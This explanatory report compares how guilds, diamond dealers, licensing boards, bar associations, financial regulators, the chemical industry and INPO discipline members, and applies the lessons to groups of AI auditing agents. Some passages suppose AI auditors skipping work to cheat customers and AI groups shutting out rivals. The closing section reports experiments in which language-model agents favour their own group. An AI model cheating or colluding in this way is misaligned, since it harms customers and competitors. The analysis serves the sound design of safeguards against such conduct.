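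Greif and Ogilvie disagree partly about what guild privileges were for. Many guilds had exclusive trading rights in their home towns. Greif treats the income from these rights as a kind of bond, because a merchant who broke an embargo could lose it. For Ogilvie, the guild's main purpose was to secure this income. The income could have served both roles, and a guild that used its privileges to discipline members could also use them against outsiders. Greif accepts that the Hanseatic League later crushed rival groups of traders, whether or not those rivals were more efficient.

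### How diamond dealers made expulsion costly

Lisa Bernstein's "Opting Out of the Legal System" (1992) describes a modern trading community, the diamond dealers of New York. They often sold valuable stones on credit, with a handshake instead of a written contract. A dishonest buyer could easily carry the stones abroad, and a lawsuit might take too long to help a seller who needed the money for the next deal. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club therefore agreed in advance to take disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators.

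The diamond dealers' club could suspend or expel a member who refused to pay what the arbitrators ordered. An expelled member lost a place to trade and a source of news about who was creditworthy. The club also belonged to a world federation of diamond exchanges, which circulated the names of defaulters, so an expelled dealer couldn't easily start again in Antwerp or Tel Aviv. Many dealers came from close-knit Orthodox Jewish communities and hoped to pass their businesses on to their children. Even those about to retire could therefore lose friends and their family's good name by cheating.

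The club generally kept an arbitration private if the loser paid. Dealers who lost a case therefore had a good reason to pay, since doing so could protect their reputations. But the privacy also meant that other dealers learned less about members who had behaved badly and then paid.

Groups of AI agents could copy the arbitration and the shared list of defaulters. Family ties and familiar faces, which helped stop an expelled dealer from returning as somebody else, would be much harder to replace. Dealers answered only for their own debts, so the club, like the Maghribis, relied mainly on individual reputation. It also relied partly on the state, because New York's courts could enforce its arbitrators' decisions.

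## Did craft guilds and licensing raise quality or keep competitors out?

Craft guilds trained workers, inspected goods and punished bad work, but they also charged newcomers heavily and turned many people away. Historians have better evidence that guilds kept competitors out than that they raised quality. Similarly, modern licensing laws usually raise pay but only sometimes improve the service.

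### What craft guilds did

A craft guild was an association of masters, who ran their own workshops in a trade such as weaving or shoemaking. It usually held the exclusive right to practise that trade in a town. Many guilds required a newcomer to work for a master, first for several years as an apprentice with little or no pay, and then as a journeyman for wages. The journeyman might also have to make a "masterpiece" to prove his skill before he could pay the fee and become a master. Some guilds also limited the number of masters. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the metal-engravers allowed at most 20 (Ogilvie, 2014, *The Economics of Guilds*).

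On paper, some guilds had all five features of an accountable membership group. In 1348, London's pewterers chose three or four trusted members to oversee everyone's metal. A member caught selling bad pewter lost the goods. A second offence also brought a punishment chosen by the city's mayor and aldermen, and a third meant permanent expulsion. Members also shared a reputation, because buyers knew their goods simply as London pewter.

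### The case that guilds improved quality

The pewterers' rules come from *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (Richardson, 2008), which argues that guild names worked like brands. A pewterer could cut costs by up to 20% by adding lead, and the buyer couldn't see the difference until the lead turned the metal grey and seeped into food. Most people bought such goods rarely, from travelling merchants, and didn't know who had made them, though they might know which town they came from. Many guilds therefore gave their goods a feature that outsiders would struggle to copy, such as an unusual weave or the note that pewter made when someone tapped it with a spoon.

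Some of these names were clearly valuable. In 1408–09, the English royal household paid between £6 and £10½ for dyed broadcloths of the same size from several towns. Modern tests have found less lead in London pewter than in competitors' pewter. But towns also differed in their wool, dyes and skills, so a high price doesn't show how much the guild's inspections contributed.

Epstein (1998) argues in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that the main purpose of craft guilds was training. Teaching an apprentice cost a master money at first, and the master recovered it only if the apprentice stayed on at low wages after becoming useful. A rival who had spent nothing on training could lure the apprentice away with better pay. Guilds could discourage this by boycotting the rival, and could also find a new master for an apprentice whose master had died.

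It is doubtful how well guilds enforced training. *Apprenticeship, training and guilds in pre-industrial Europe* (Wallis, 2005) found little evidence that they successfully policed apprenticeships. Between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out, and 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirements, according to Ogilvie's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*.

### What Ogilvie counted

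Historians can find a guild to fit almost any theory of guilds, so Ogilvie set out to establish what was typical. For *The European Guilds* (2019), Ogilvie collected 17,384 observations from 1,032 sources, mostly other historians' studies of particular guilds. The observations cover 23 European societies over about nine centuries. Of these, 12,051 describe something a guild did, such as restricting entry or inspecting goods, and 5,333 are numerical.

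Some of the results appear in Ogilvie (2020), in *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness*:

| What Ogilvie measured | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee to become a master | 276 days of a labourer's wages | 1,102 guilds |
| Fee for masters' sons | 43% of what other local applicants paid | 245 guilds |
| Members who were sons of existing members | 37% | 499 guilds |
| Household heads who were guild masters | 36% | 47 towns |

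Well under 1% of guilds let women become masters. Most also kept out Jews and anyone without town citizenship, and some German guilds demanded proof of eight legitimately born great-grandparents. Guilds spent heavily on lobbying to defend these privileges. It took an average of 28% of spending in 14 guilds whose accounts Ogilvie examined, according to an extract from her book in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The European Guilds* (2019).

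The observations aren't a random sample of Europe's tens of thousands of guilds. In *The European Guilds*, a review of the book, de Vries (2019) points out that nearly half come from the Low Countries and German-speaking lands. The observations also mix events with written rules and with complaints by people who had an interest in the matter. In another review, Schalk (2020) objects that many sons would have followed their fathers' trades without any guild, and that in the northern Netherlands masters' sons made up only 11.9% of new masters. These are good reasons to distrust the exact averages, but much weaker reasons to doubt the high fees or the near-total exclusion of women.

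Epstein explains the fees more favourably, as "a mortgage on trust". A stranger who had paid a lot to join would be reluctant to risk losing membership by cheating, while a master's son was already known and needed less of a guarantee. But favouritism would also explain why sons paid less, and Epstein's explanation doesn't account for guilds selling places to people who hadn't trained. The ribbon-makers of Rouen admitted a third of their masters through paid "privileges", more than half as masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship, and less than a tenth after a guild apprenticeship.

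Epstein also doubts that guilds were strong enough to keep many people out. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Ogilvie replies that outsiders who worked illegally faced higher costs and risks, and that people wouldn't have paid so much to join a guild, or bribed its officials to leave them alone, if its privileges had been worthless. When some Dutch towns forced their guilds to lower entry barriers in the 1750s, many poorer people, especially women, entered the trades.

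### Did the inspections work?

Court records from Winchester, London and Salisbury show that guilds punished members for shoddy goods. Ogilvie (2014) argues that the penalties were usually too mild to deter anyone, and that inspectors mostly checked things buyers could see for themselves, such as the size of a cloth. A German guild inspector complained in 1660 that anyone who criticised the inspections "incurs great enmity". Ogilvie supports this argument with cases and doesn't count penalties. Even a count would be hard to interpret, because few fines could mean either that members worked well or that inspectors ignored bad work.

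Trades without guilds show that guilds weren't necessary for good quality. In the eighteenth century, the West Riding of Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry without guild inspections. Merchants examined the cloth when they bought it. Some of it was cheap and poor, but Venetian lacemakers, who also had no guild, made fine lace. Guilds may still have helped where buyers couldn't inspect the goods, as with leaded pewter. Code audits are closer to that case, because buyers can't easily check their quality.

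Quality rules could also keep out goods that customers wanted. In 1661, a German guild refused to approve Jacob Zeyher's cloth because it was terrible and very cheap. Zeyher answered that the people of Offenburg liked it that way. A group of AI auditors could likewise refuse to approve a member's quick $5 check, even if the customers didn't need a $50 audit and couldn't afford one.

### What licensing does to pay, employment and quality

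A modern occupational licence resembles guild membership in that people can't legally do the job without one. In "Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market" (2013), Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger surveyed workers across the United States and found that 29% needed a government licence. Licensed workers earned about 18% more than otherwise similar unlicensed workers. Government certification, which lets anyone do the work but reserves a title for people who qualify, had a much smaller effect on pay.

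Licensed workers might have earned more anyway, for reasons the survey didn't measure. Kleiner and Evan Soltas partly addressed this problem in "A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" (2023) by comparing the same occupations in states that license them to different degrees. They estimated that going from no licensing to full licensing raises hourly pay by about 15% and reduces employment in the occupation by about 29%. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduces the number of workers by 17–27%.

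The evidence on quality is more mixed. Kleiner and Soltas inferred quality from how much of a service people still buy when its price rises. By this measure, customers valued licensed work more, enough to offset about 80% of the increase in wages. But after allowing for the cost of training, licensing still reduced the total benefit to workers and customers from the occupation by about 12%. These figures depend on the researchers' model and describe occupations that only some states license, so they may not apply to surgeons, whom every state licenses.

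Studies that measure results directly have found both successes and failures. Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and estimated that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Kleiner and colleagues (2016) found that stricter limits on what nurse practitioners can do without a doctor raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths.

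The closest parallel to an agent marketplace is the online home-repair platform that Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied in "Consumer Protection in an Online World". Customers responded more to reviews and prices than to whether the platform had verified a worker's licence. Stricter licensing laws were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. However, these customers could read reviews by other customers, which are much harder to fake than an agent's ratings.

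Licensing laws can have both public and private motives. Nicholas Carollo and colleagues (2025) traced American licensing laws from 1870 to 2020 and found that states tended to license risky occupations earlier, but also that a state was more likely to license an occupation once its workers had formed a professional association.

### Why pay can rise when the service doesn't improve

Suppose 100 auditors charge $50 a job, and a new rule requires each of them to pass a $1,000 exam that has nothing to do with auditing. If 29 quit, customers must compete for the remaining 71, and the price of the same audit might rise 15%, to $57.50.

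The auditors may not be much better off either. One who does 25 jobs a year earns an extra $187.50 and takes more than five years to recover the cost of the exam. So higher pay may be compensation for a pointless expense, or it may result from better work or from the least able workers leaving. You can't tell which from pay alone, so a membership group can't prove the value of its standards by pointing to its members' higher prices.

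### Why costly expulsion needs valuable membership

An entry rule can screen out bad applicants, make expulsion costly, or protect members' income from competition. Screening can work even if members earn no more than outsiders, but expulsion is usually costly only if they earn more. A member who could earn just as much outside the group wouldn't mind leaving.

Let *V* be the extra income that a member expects from staying in the group, in today's money, and *F* the fee for joining. An expelled operator who can return under a new name will pay *F* if membership is worth more than that, and otherwise will stay out. Expulsion therefore costs the smaller of *V* and *F*. If cheating brings a gain *G* and the group catches a cheat with probability *p*, expulsion deters cheating when

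*p* × (the smaller of *V* and *F*) ≥ *G*

For example, an auditor who skips $40 of computing on each of 15 jobs gains $600. If the group then has a 30% chance of catching and expelling the auditor, expulsion must cost the auditor at least $2,000 to deter this.

| Fee to rejoin | Extra income from membership | Cost of expulsion | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | $20 | No |
| $2,000 | $0 | $0 | No |
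| $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Just |

The middle row shows the problem with Epstein's "mortgage on trust". A member who has already paid a non-refundable fee can't lose it again, so the fee deters cheating only if membership will bring extra income in future.

Customers provide that income. An auditor who expects to do 50 more jobs as a member would have to earn an extra $40 on each for membership to be worth $2,000, which would almost double the $50 price. For new members, the extra income might only repay their fee. The economist Carl Shapiro similarly showed in 1983 that the higher price of a trusted product can be a normal return on the cost of earning that trust. But members who joined when the fee was low would earn back more than they paid, and they would have a reason to raise the fee further to keep out competitors.

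### Cheaper ways to give members something to lose

A refundable bond gives a member something to lose without raising prices as much. If locking up money costs 10% a year, a $2,000 bond costs $200 a year, or $8 a job for an auditor who does 25 jobs a year, which is a fifth of the $40 premium. But if the group keeps forfeited bonds, members can profit by expelling an innocent colleague. Someone outside the group should therefore hold the bonds, and any forfeited money should go to injured customers.

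Probation makes returning expensive and also tells the group something about the newcomer. Rerunning a newcomer's first ten audits at the newcomer's expense costs $400. Adding a $1,600 bond would bring the total to the same $2,000, provided that an expelled member would want to come back. Probation alone would have to last 50 audits, or two years of this auditor's work, to reach that amount.

An open test admits everyone who passes, with no limit on numbers. Suppose a careful auditor finds 95% of planted flaws and a careless one finds 70%. If each checks 20 programs with one planted flaw apiece and must find at least 17, 98% of careful auditors pass and only 11% of careless ones do. A careful auditor would spend $800 on computing to take the test. A careless one that could keep trying under new names would pass after about nine attempts on average, so the group would need to charge for each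 attempt or know who runs each applicant. Existing members benefit when applicants fail, so someone else should set the pass mark.

Rival groups would make it harder for any one group to overcharge or to reject good applicants. They could share lists of expelled operators while still competing on price and making their own admission decisions. But operators would need a way to appeal false entries. Otherwise, one hostile group could shut a competitor out of the whole market.

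### Which agents would be shut out?

If customers dealt only with members, small developers would have the most trouble. An auditor that does 25 jobs a year at a profit of $10 each earns $250, so a $2,000 bond is eight years' profit. The test alone costs more than three years' profit, a higher barrier relative to income than the average guild fee. The developer might also have to pay for the test again after changing the agent's configuration.

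The group could reduce the bond by checking each of a small developer's jobs before allowing the next one, though this would slow the work. The developer could then gain only $40 before a check, so with the same 30% chance of detection, a bond of about $133 would be enough. Shortening the test is riskier. A test of five programs costs only $200, but if the group requires a perfect score, it will reject 23% of careful auditors and still admit 17% of careless ones.

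A group might also refuse agents built on openly released models, because anyone can alter such a model and its developer can't control how people use it. The developer couldn't sensibly guarantee every operator, since $2,000 for each of 1,000 operators would be $2 million. It would be fairer to admit the operator instead of the model, and to give every configuration the same $800 test. An open model also has one advantage, because an operator who keeps a copy knows the supplier can't change it without notice. A list of approved models would be easier to administer, but members who sold or relied on those models would gain from keeping it short.

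Foreign operators may lack identity documents that the group can check, and may be beyond the reach of its courts. A larger bond can make up for the group being unable to sue. If the group expects to recover $500 by suing a domestic cheat, it could ask domestic operators for a $1,500 bond and foreign ones for $2,000. This would still favour domestic operators, but far less than a ban on foreign ones would. A trusted group in the foreign operator's country could also provide the extra $500.

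Honest newcomers would have to pay for probation, and ten reruns at $40 each would use up their profit from 40 jobs. The group could lend them the $400 and collect $8 a job over the next 50 jobs. But a cheat who returned as a newcomer would get the same loan, so the bond alone would have to provide the full $2,000 deterrent. Waiving probation for members' friends instead would repeat the guilds' favouritism towards masters' sons.

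These barriers do less harm if agents can find work without joining. A marketplace that labels members but lets everyone sell offers something like certification, which had a much smaller effect on pay than licensing did in Kleiner and Krueger's survey. Customers who want a cheap audit can still buy one from an outsider, and a group that sets its fees too high will lose business. But expelled members can also find work outside the group, so expulsion deters them less and the group has to rely more on bonds.

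## How well do professions discipline their own members?

The bodies that discipline American lawyers and financial advisers have let many bad members stay or return, even though they knew who those members were. The nuclear power industry's own inspectors seem to have done much better, but they had the backing of a regulator and an insurer.

### From complaint to disbarment

An American lawyer needs a state licence, which the state's highest court can take away. In some states the court runs the disciplinary system itself, while in others a bar association runs most of it.

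Lawyer discipline usually starts with a complaint from a client. Staff discard complaints that describe no breach of the rules and investigate the others. If they find enough evidence, they file formal charges, which a panel hears much as a court would. Penalties range from a private warning, through public reprimand, probation and suspension, to disbarment, which takes away the lawyer's right to practise.

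The legal news site JD Supra published figures for each stage of the disciplinary process in Virginia, which had about 31,700 active lawyers in the year to June 2020.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 3,091 |
| Complaints screened out early | 2,440 |
| Cases dismissed later | 473 |
| Lawyers disciplined privately | 54 |
| Lawyers disciplined publicly | 74 |
| Lawyers suspended | 20 |
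| Licences revoked | 27 (34 by the bar counsel's count) |

More recent figures from other states also show that few complaints reach a formal stage. The Ohio Board of Professional Conduct counted 4,306 grievances and 44 new formal complaints in 2025. *After the Complaint*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, reports that an assistance programme in Massachusetts handled 3,773 complaints that year and referred about 5% for formal investigation.

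Disciplinary agencies in 45 states and the District of Columbia received 83,073 complaints about lawyers in 2018, according to American Bar Association figures reported in the insurer Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*. That year 2,872 lawyers received public discipline, and 631 of them were disbarred, roughly one disbarment for every 130 complaints. The association's 2019 survey counted 2,308 disciplined lawyers, about 0.2% of those in practice, according to the Federalist Society's *Profile of the Legal Profession*.

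We can't tell from these rates whether the system is too lenient. Many clients complain because they lost a case or misunderstood what their lawyer told them, and a good system would dismiss those complaints too.

Lawyers also have little financial reason to watch each other. Ohio's lawyers pay into a fund that compensates clients whose lawyers stole from them. It paid out $633,885 in 2025, or about $15 for each of the state's roughly 43,000 active lawyers.

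### Forty years of complaints about Thomas Girardi

Thomas Girardi, a famous Los Angeles trial lawyer, stole from his clients. The State Bar of California (2022) disclosed that it had opened 205 disciplinary matters about him over 40 years. About 120 involved client trust accounts, where lawyers hold their clients' money. The bar already had 136 of the 205 matters before 18 December 2020, when his firm's finances were publicly collapsing.

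The California Supreme Court disbarred the lawyer Tom Girardi in June 2022, and a federal jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2024. Of the 205 disciplinary matters against him, three led to the disbarment and 64 others closed because of it, the ABA Journal reports. Another 13 ended in nonpublic measures. A client who looked him up before his firm collapsed would have found no public discipline.

The bar commissioned two outside investigations. In the first, the attorney Alyse Lazar read 115 old files and found that staff had closed some complaints without a full investigation and others despite facts that called for discipline. In the second, a law firm interviewed 74 witnesses and described Girardi's efforts to buy relationships at the bar, according to the State Bar of California. The firm concluded that his connections had more likely than not affected how the bar handled complaints against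 him.

The problem went beyond one well-connected man. California's state auditor found that the bar had closed other cases too early and let repeat offenders escape discipline, Courthouse News reported. The bar agreed to release the disciplinary records only after the *Los Angeles Times* sued for them, according to a background paper by the California Assembly Judiciary Committee.

Before 2022, the State Bar of California had a rule against stealing from client trust accounts but relied on complaints to find out who was breaking it. That year it gained the power, for the first time, to make lawyers report all their client trust accounts, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

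A group of AI auditors could easily have a member as hard to discipline as Girardi. If one operator brought in a third of the group's business, the other members would lose a lot by expelling it, and the staff who handled complaints might depend on its fees.

### Separating the regulator from the lobby

England and Wales tried to solve a related conflict of interest. The Law Society used to regulate solicitors while campaigning on their behalf. After a critical review by David Clementi in 2004, Parliament passed the Legal Services Act 2007, which requires professional bodies to keep regulation independent of their work representing members.

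The Law Society now represents solicitors, while the Solicitors Regulation Authority writes their rules, investigates them and brings serious cases before a separate tribunal that can strike them off. The Bar Council and the Bar Standards Board divide the work for barristers in the same way. The Legal Services Board oversees these regulators, and most of its members, including the chair, must be non-lawyers. It can set targets for the regulators, direct them and fine them. An ombudsman handles clients' complaints about poor service.

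A separate regulator has one less reason to protect members, but it can still be incompetent. When the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023, tens of millions of pounds of clients' money was missing. A review for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the Solicitors Regulation Authority, found that the Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. The board didn't prevent this failure, but it could investigate and publish the findings without a newspaper having to sue for them.

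California separated the two roles in 2018, when the State Bar handed its trade-association work to a new body. Most of the pre-collapse complaints about Girardi came before then, so his case is a poor test of the reform. But his influence reportedly ran through personal ties to people at the bar, which the separation wouldn't have ended.

### When another firm hires the offender

Expulsion also does little if another group admits the expelled member. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied this among US financial advisers. It used BrokerCheck, a public database run by the industry's self-regulatory body, FINRA, which held the disciplinary records of about 1.2 million advisers for 2005 to 2015.

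About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. These records include settlements with customers, so they don't always reflect proven wrongdoing. Roughly a third of the offenders had offended more than once. Egan and colleagues calculated in an earlier version of their paper that advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

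About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. As a result, only about 28 of every 100 offenders were out of the industry after a year.

The new employers tended to have worse records and lower pay, so the offenders did suffer. Egan and colleagues suggest that such firms survive by serving customers who don't know how to check an adviser. Anyone could look up a record in a free database, as the trade publication PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* notes, but unsophisticated investors don't know the database exists.

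The advisers' case is discouraging for groups of AI agents that plan to share lists of expelled operators. The advisers had real names, permanent records and no way to copy themselves, yet sharing information wasn't enough. A list helps only if the groups that read it have a reason to turn offenders away.

The auditor in the earlier example gains $600 by cheating, has a 30% chance of being caught, and would lose $2,000 if expelled, which is just enough to deter cheating. If the auditor has a 44% chance of immediately joining an equally valuable group for free, the average loss from expulsion falls to $1,120. The group would then have to catch about 54% of cheats, instead of 30%, to deter cheating.

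One remedy is for a marketplace to ask for a larger bond from any group that admits an expelled operator, so that the group pays for the risk it takes on. FINRA has had a similar power since 2022, when it became able to require firms with unusually bad disciplinary histories to set money aside. Unlike a permanent ban, a larger bond would still let an operator who had reformed find work.

### A chemical industry club without an iron fist

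In the 1980s, American chemical companies learned how much their reputations depended on one another. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its Responsible Care programme in the United States in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but didn't say how much pollution a company had to cut. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but it had never done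 so for breaking the codes when King and Lenox examined the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They used official reports of toxic emissions and weighted each chemical so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level they expected for its size and line of business.

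Members were dirtier than similar non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in the rate of improvement disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test is stricter, but it had little data because few firms joined or left. They found no sign in either analysis that membership sped up improvement. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half across the industry, so a company could truthfully advertise large improvements that the programme had not caused.

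The companies that joined may have been those that found it hardest to cut pollution, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For instance, if local rules force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but its plant in Louisiana faces no new pressure. They still found no reduction in pollution relative to non-members. In several of their estimates, members' plants did 7–9% worse on toxic air pollution for their size.

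The record on accidents is better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Another of their methods put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Members may do better on accidents than on emissions because an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, while a slightly higher level of routine emissions does neither. The models of shared reputation also predict that members will take the most care to avoid failures that outsiders can see.

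The programme made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. A certifier can confirm that a company has the required management system without ensuring that anyone uses it well.

The programme may even have weakened the pressure that led companies to create it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, found that the harm one company's accident did to other companies increased after a major crisis and fell once the industry had set up the programme. Investors and the public may have had good reason to see members as safer, given the accident results. But if a group's label protects members from each other's scandals, they have less reason to police each other.

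### Why nuclear operators let rivals inspect them

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 threatened every nuclear operator in the United States, and the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another bad accident anywhere could have destroyed all the operators. He judged the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

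Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Its 22 members fund most of its budget of about $110 million a year, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). INPO has about 375 staff, including employees on loan from the industry, and borrows hundreds more people each year for short visits.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected plants, while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants just for that visit. An inspection took five or six weeks, including two on site, and the team watched people work and read their paperwork.

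INPO then graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out every grade. About 40% of sites got a 1. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown, although no site had received one since the late 1980s. INPO shared useful lessons with all members after removing the plant's name, so a plant risked less by admitting a mistake.

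The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) earned its reputation for toughness at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't respond well enough, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a shutdown. INPO then convened an industry panel that condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

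Members' power to embarrass each other is only part of the explanation, because INPO also has a federal regulator behind it. King and Lenox, who contrast INPO with Responsible Care, repeat Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO asks members to report their own breaches of federal rules, and makes sure the regulator learns of any they don't report.

The operators' mutual insurer also uses INPO's findings. It charges less to insure sites with better grades, and according to the Deepwater Horizon commission, its board would quickly consider ending the cover of any company that left INPO. A company suspended from INPO could therefore lose its insurance. Federal law also requires operators of other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Devanney thinks this shared liability explains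 INPO better than any change in the industry's morals. That is plausible, but Congress introduced the arrangement in 1975, and operators created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

INPO's own effect is hard to measure. Plants have become more reliable, and workers receive much less radiation than in the 1980s. But every operator joined, so unlike in the chemical industry, there are no non-members to compare them with. The regulator also became stricter after the accident. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that reactors ran more reliably after deregulation and mergers gave their owners a stronger reason to keep them running.

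INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, points out that INPO's standards are higher than the regulator's, so any plant that falls below the legal minimum must have failed INPO's standards first, and INPO should have caught the decline. INPO's reports are confidential, which may encourage staff to speak frankly but also prevents neighbours of a badly rated plant from learning its grade.

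### When dentists police their competitors

A profession can also use its disciplinary powers against people who aren't members. *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015), by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a state dental board made up of six dentists elected by other dentists, a dental hygienist and a consumer representative. When people without dental licences began to offer cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. The board sent 47 official letters telling the newcomers to stop, and they left the market.

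The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an illegal restraint on competition. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that antitrust law doesn't apply to a state's own policies. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The Court held that a board controlled by people who work in the market they regulate is exempt from antitrust law only if it follows a clear state policy and the state actively supervises it.

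The Court set out what active supervision requires:

- The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, and not just whether the board followed its procedures.
- The supervisor must be able to veto or change the decision.
- The state must really supervise, because having the power to do so isn't enough.
- The supervisor can't be someone who works in the same market.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board's status as a state agency should have settled the matter. He also warned that states would struggle to tell when practising members controlled a board. The ruling means that competitors can't use the state's name to escape antitrust law when nobody independent checks their decisions. It doesn't ban self-regulation or make every decision by an unsupervised board illegal.

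A private group of AI auditors wouldn't have this immunity, but the Court's test would still be useful to a government or marketplace that let such a group decide who may sell audits. Suppose the group rejects a competent auditor for charging less than its members do. A supervisor who only confirms that the committee met and voted would miss the problem, but one with the power to rerun the applicant's test and overturn the rejection might catch it.

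Antitrust law can also make honest discipline harder. King and Lenox note that it limits how far companies in the same industry can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, which partly explains why the chemical association was so lenient. Supervision by someone outside the market could help with both problems, because it would make expulsions easier to defend and unfair ones easier to reverse. A separate danger is that membership might help agents fix prices.

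### What INPO had that the others lacked

The table compares the systems as they worked in the periods described above.

| System | What other members lose when one does wrong | Who looks for bad work | Who outside can act | What removal means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lawyers | A small sum through compensation funds | Mostly nobody, until a client complains | The state's highest court | Loss of the right to practise in that state |
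| Financial advisers | The firm's money and reputation | The firm and its regulators | Regulators, and customers who check records | Loss of a job, though many find another |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Some of the industry's reputation | Each company assesses itself | Environmental regulators, but not to enforce the programme's codes | Nobody expelled for breaking the codes |
| INPO | The industry's reputation, and part of the cost of a major accident | Teams that include staff from other companies | The federal regulator and the insurer | Probably much harder to get insurance |

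INPO seems to have done better because it found problems through its own inspections, and its findings mattered to a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that could charge more to cover one. Shared exposure to accidents can't by itself explain the difference. Chemical companies also suffered for each other's accidents, which led them to write codes but not to check whether anyone followed them. The power to expel members doesn't explain it either, since courts can disbar any lawyer and the chemical association could have expelled any company.

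These are only a few cases, and INPO had other advantages that forty competing auditors would lack. It had few members to watch, and they ran similar plants and, for most of INPO's early history, didn't compete for customers. A nuclear plant also can't move and reopen under a new name.

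## How do AI agents respond to group membership, norms and sanctions?

AI agents built on language models readily copy what they see their group doing, and they withhold rewards from members who cheat. But experiments have found little evidence that punishing an agent makes it behave better. Changing its instructions or role works more reliably, and its operator normally controls both.

A sanction could work in two ways. The agent might change its conduct because it reads about a penalty or expects one. Or the penalty might cost the operator money, and the operator might respond by reconfiguring or withdrawing the agent. We can infer little about one mechanism from evidence about the other, because an agent that ignores every reprimand may still have an operator who wants to avoid losing a bond.

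### Do agents favour their own group?

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, ran about 4,400 small societies of agents. Most had eight members in two groups with meaningless names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and a log recorded who had given what to whom. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether it could see the group names. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other.

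The results depended heavily on whether agents had to give away all ten points or could keep some for themselves. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini, one of fifteen OpenAI models that Chen tested.

| Version | Favouritism from the group name alone | Extra favouritism after ten rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| Costless | 6.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Costly | 1.8 points | 3.8 points |

Most of the other models followed the same pattern. Among the twelve that responded strongly to a group name alone when agents could not keep points, the typical effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could. Shared history then mattered more, adding 3.5 to 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models. Agents also extended this favouritism to strangers with the same group name.

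Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what agents were learning from history. When everyone in the log had shared equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When the agent's own group had favoured the other side, the agent also favoured the other side, on all fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. In another test, the available member of the agent's own group had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models preferred the outsider, while the four smallest still preferred the member of their own group.

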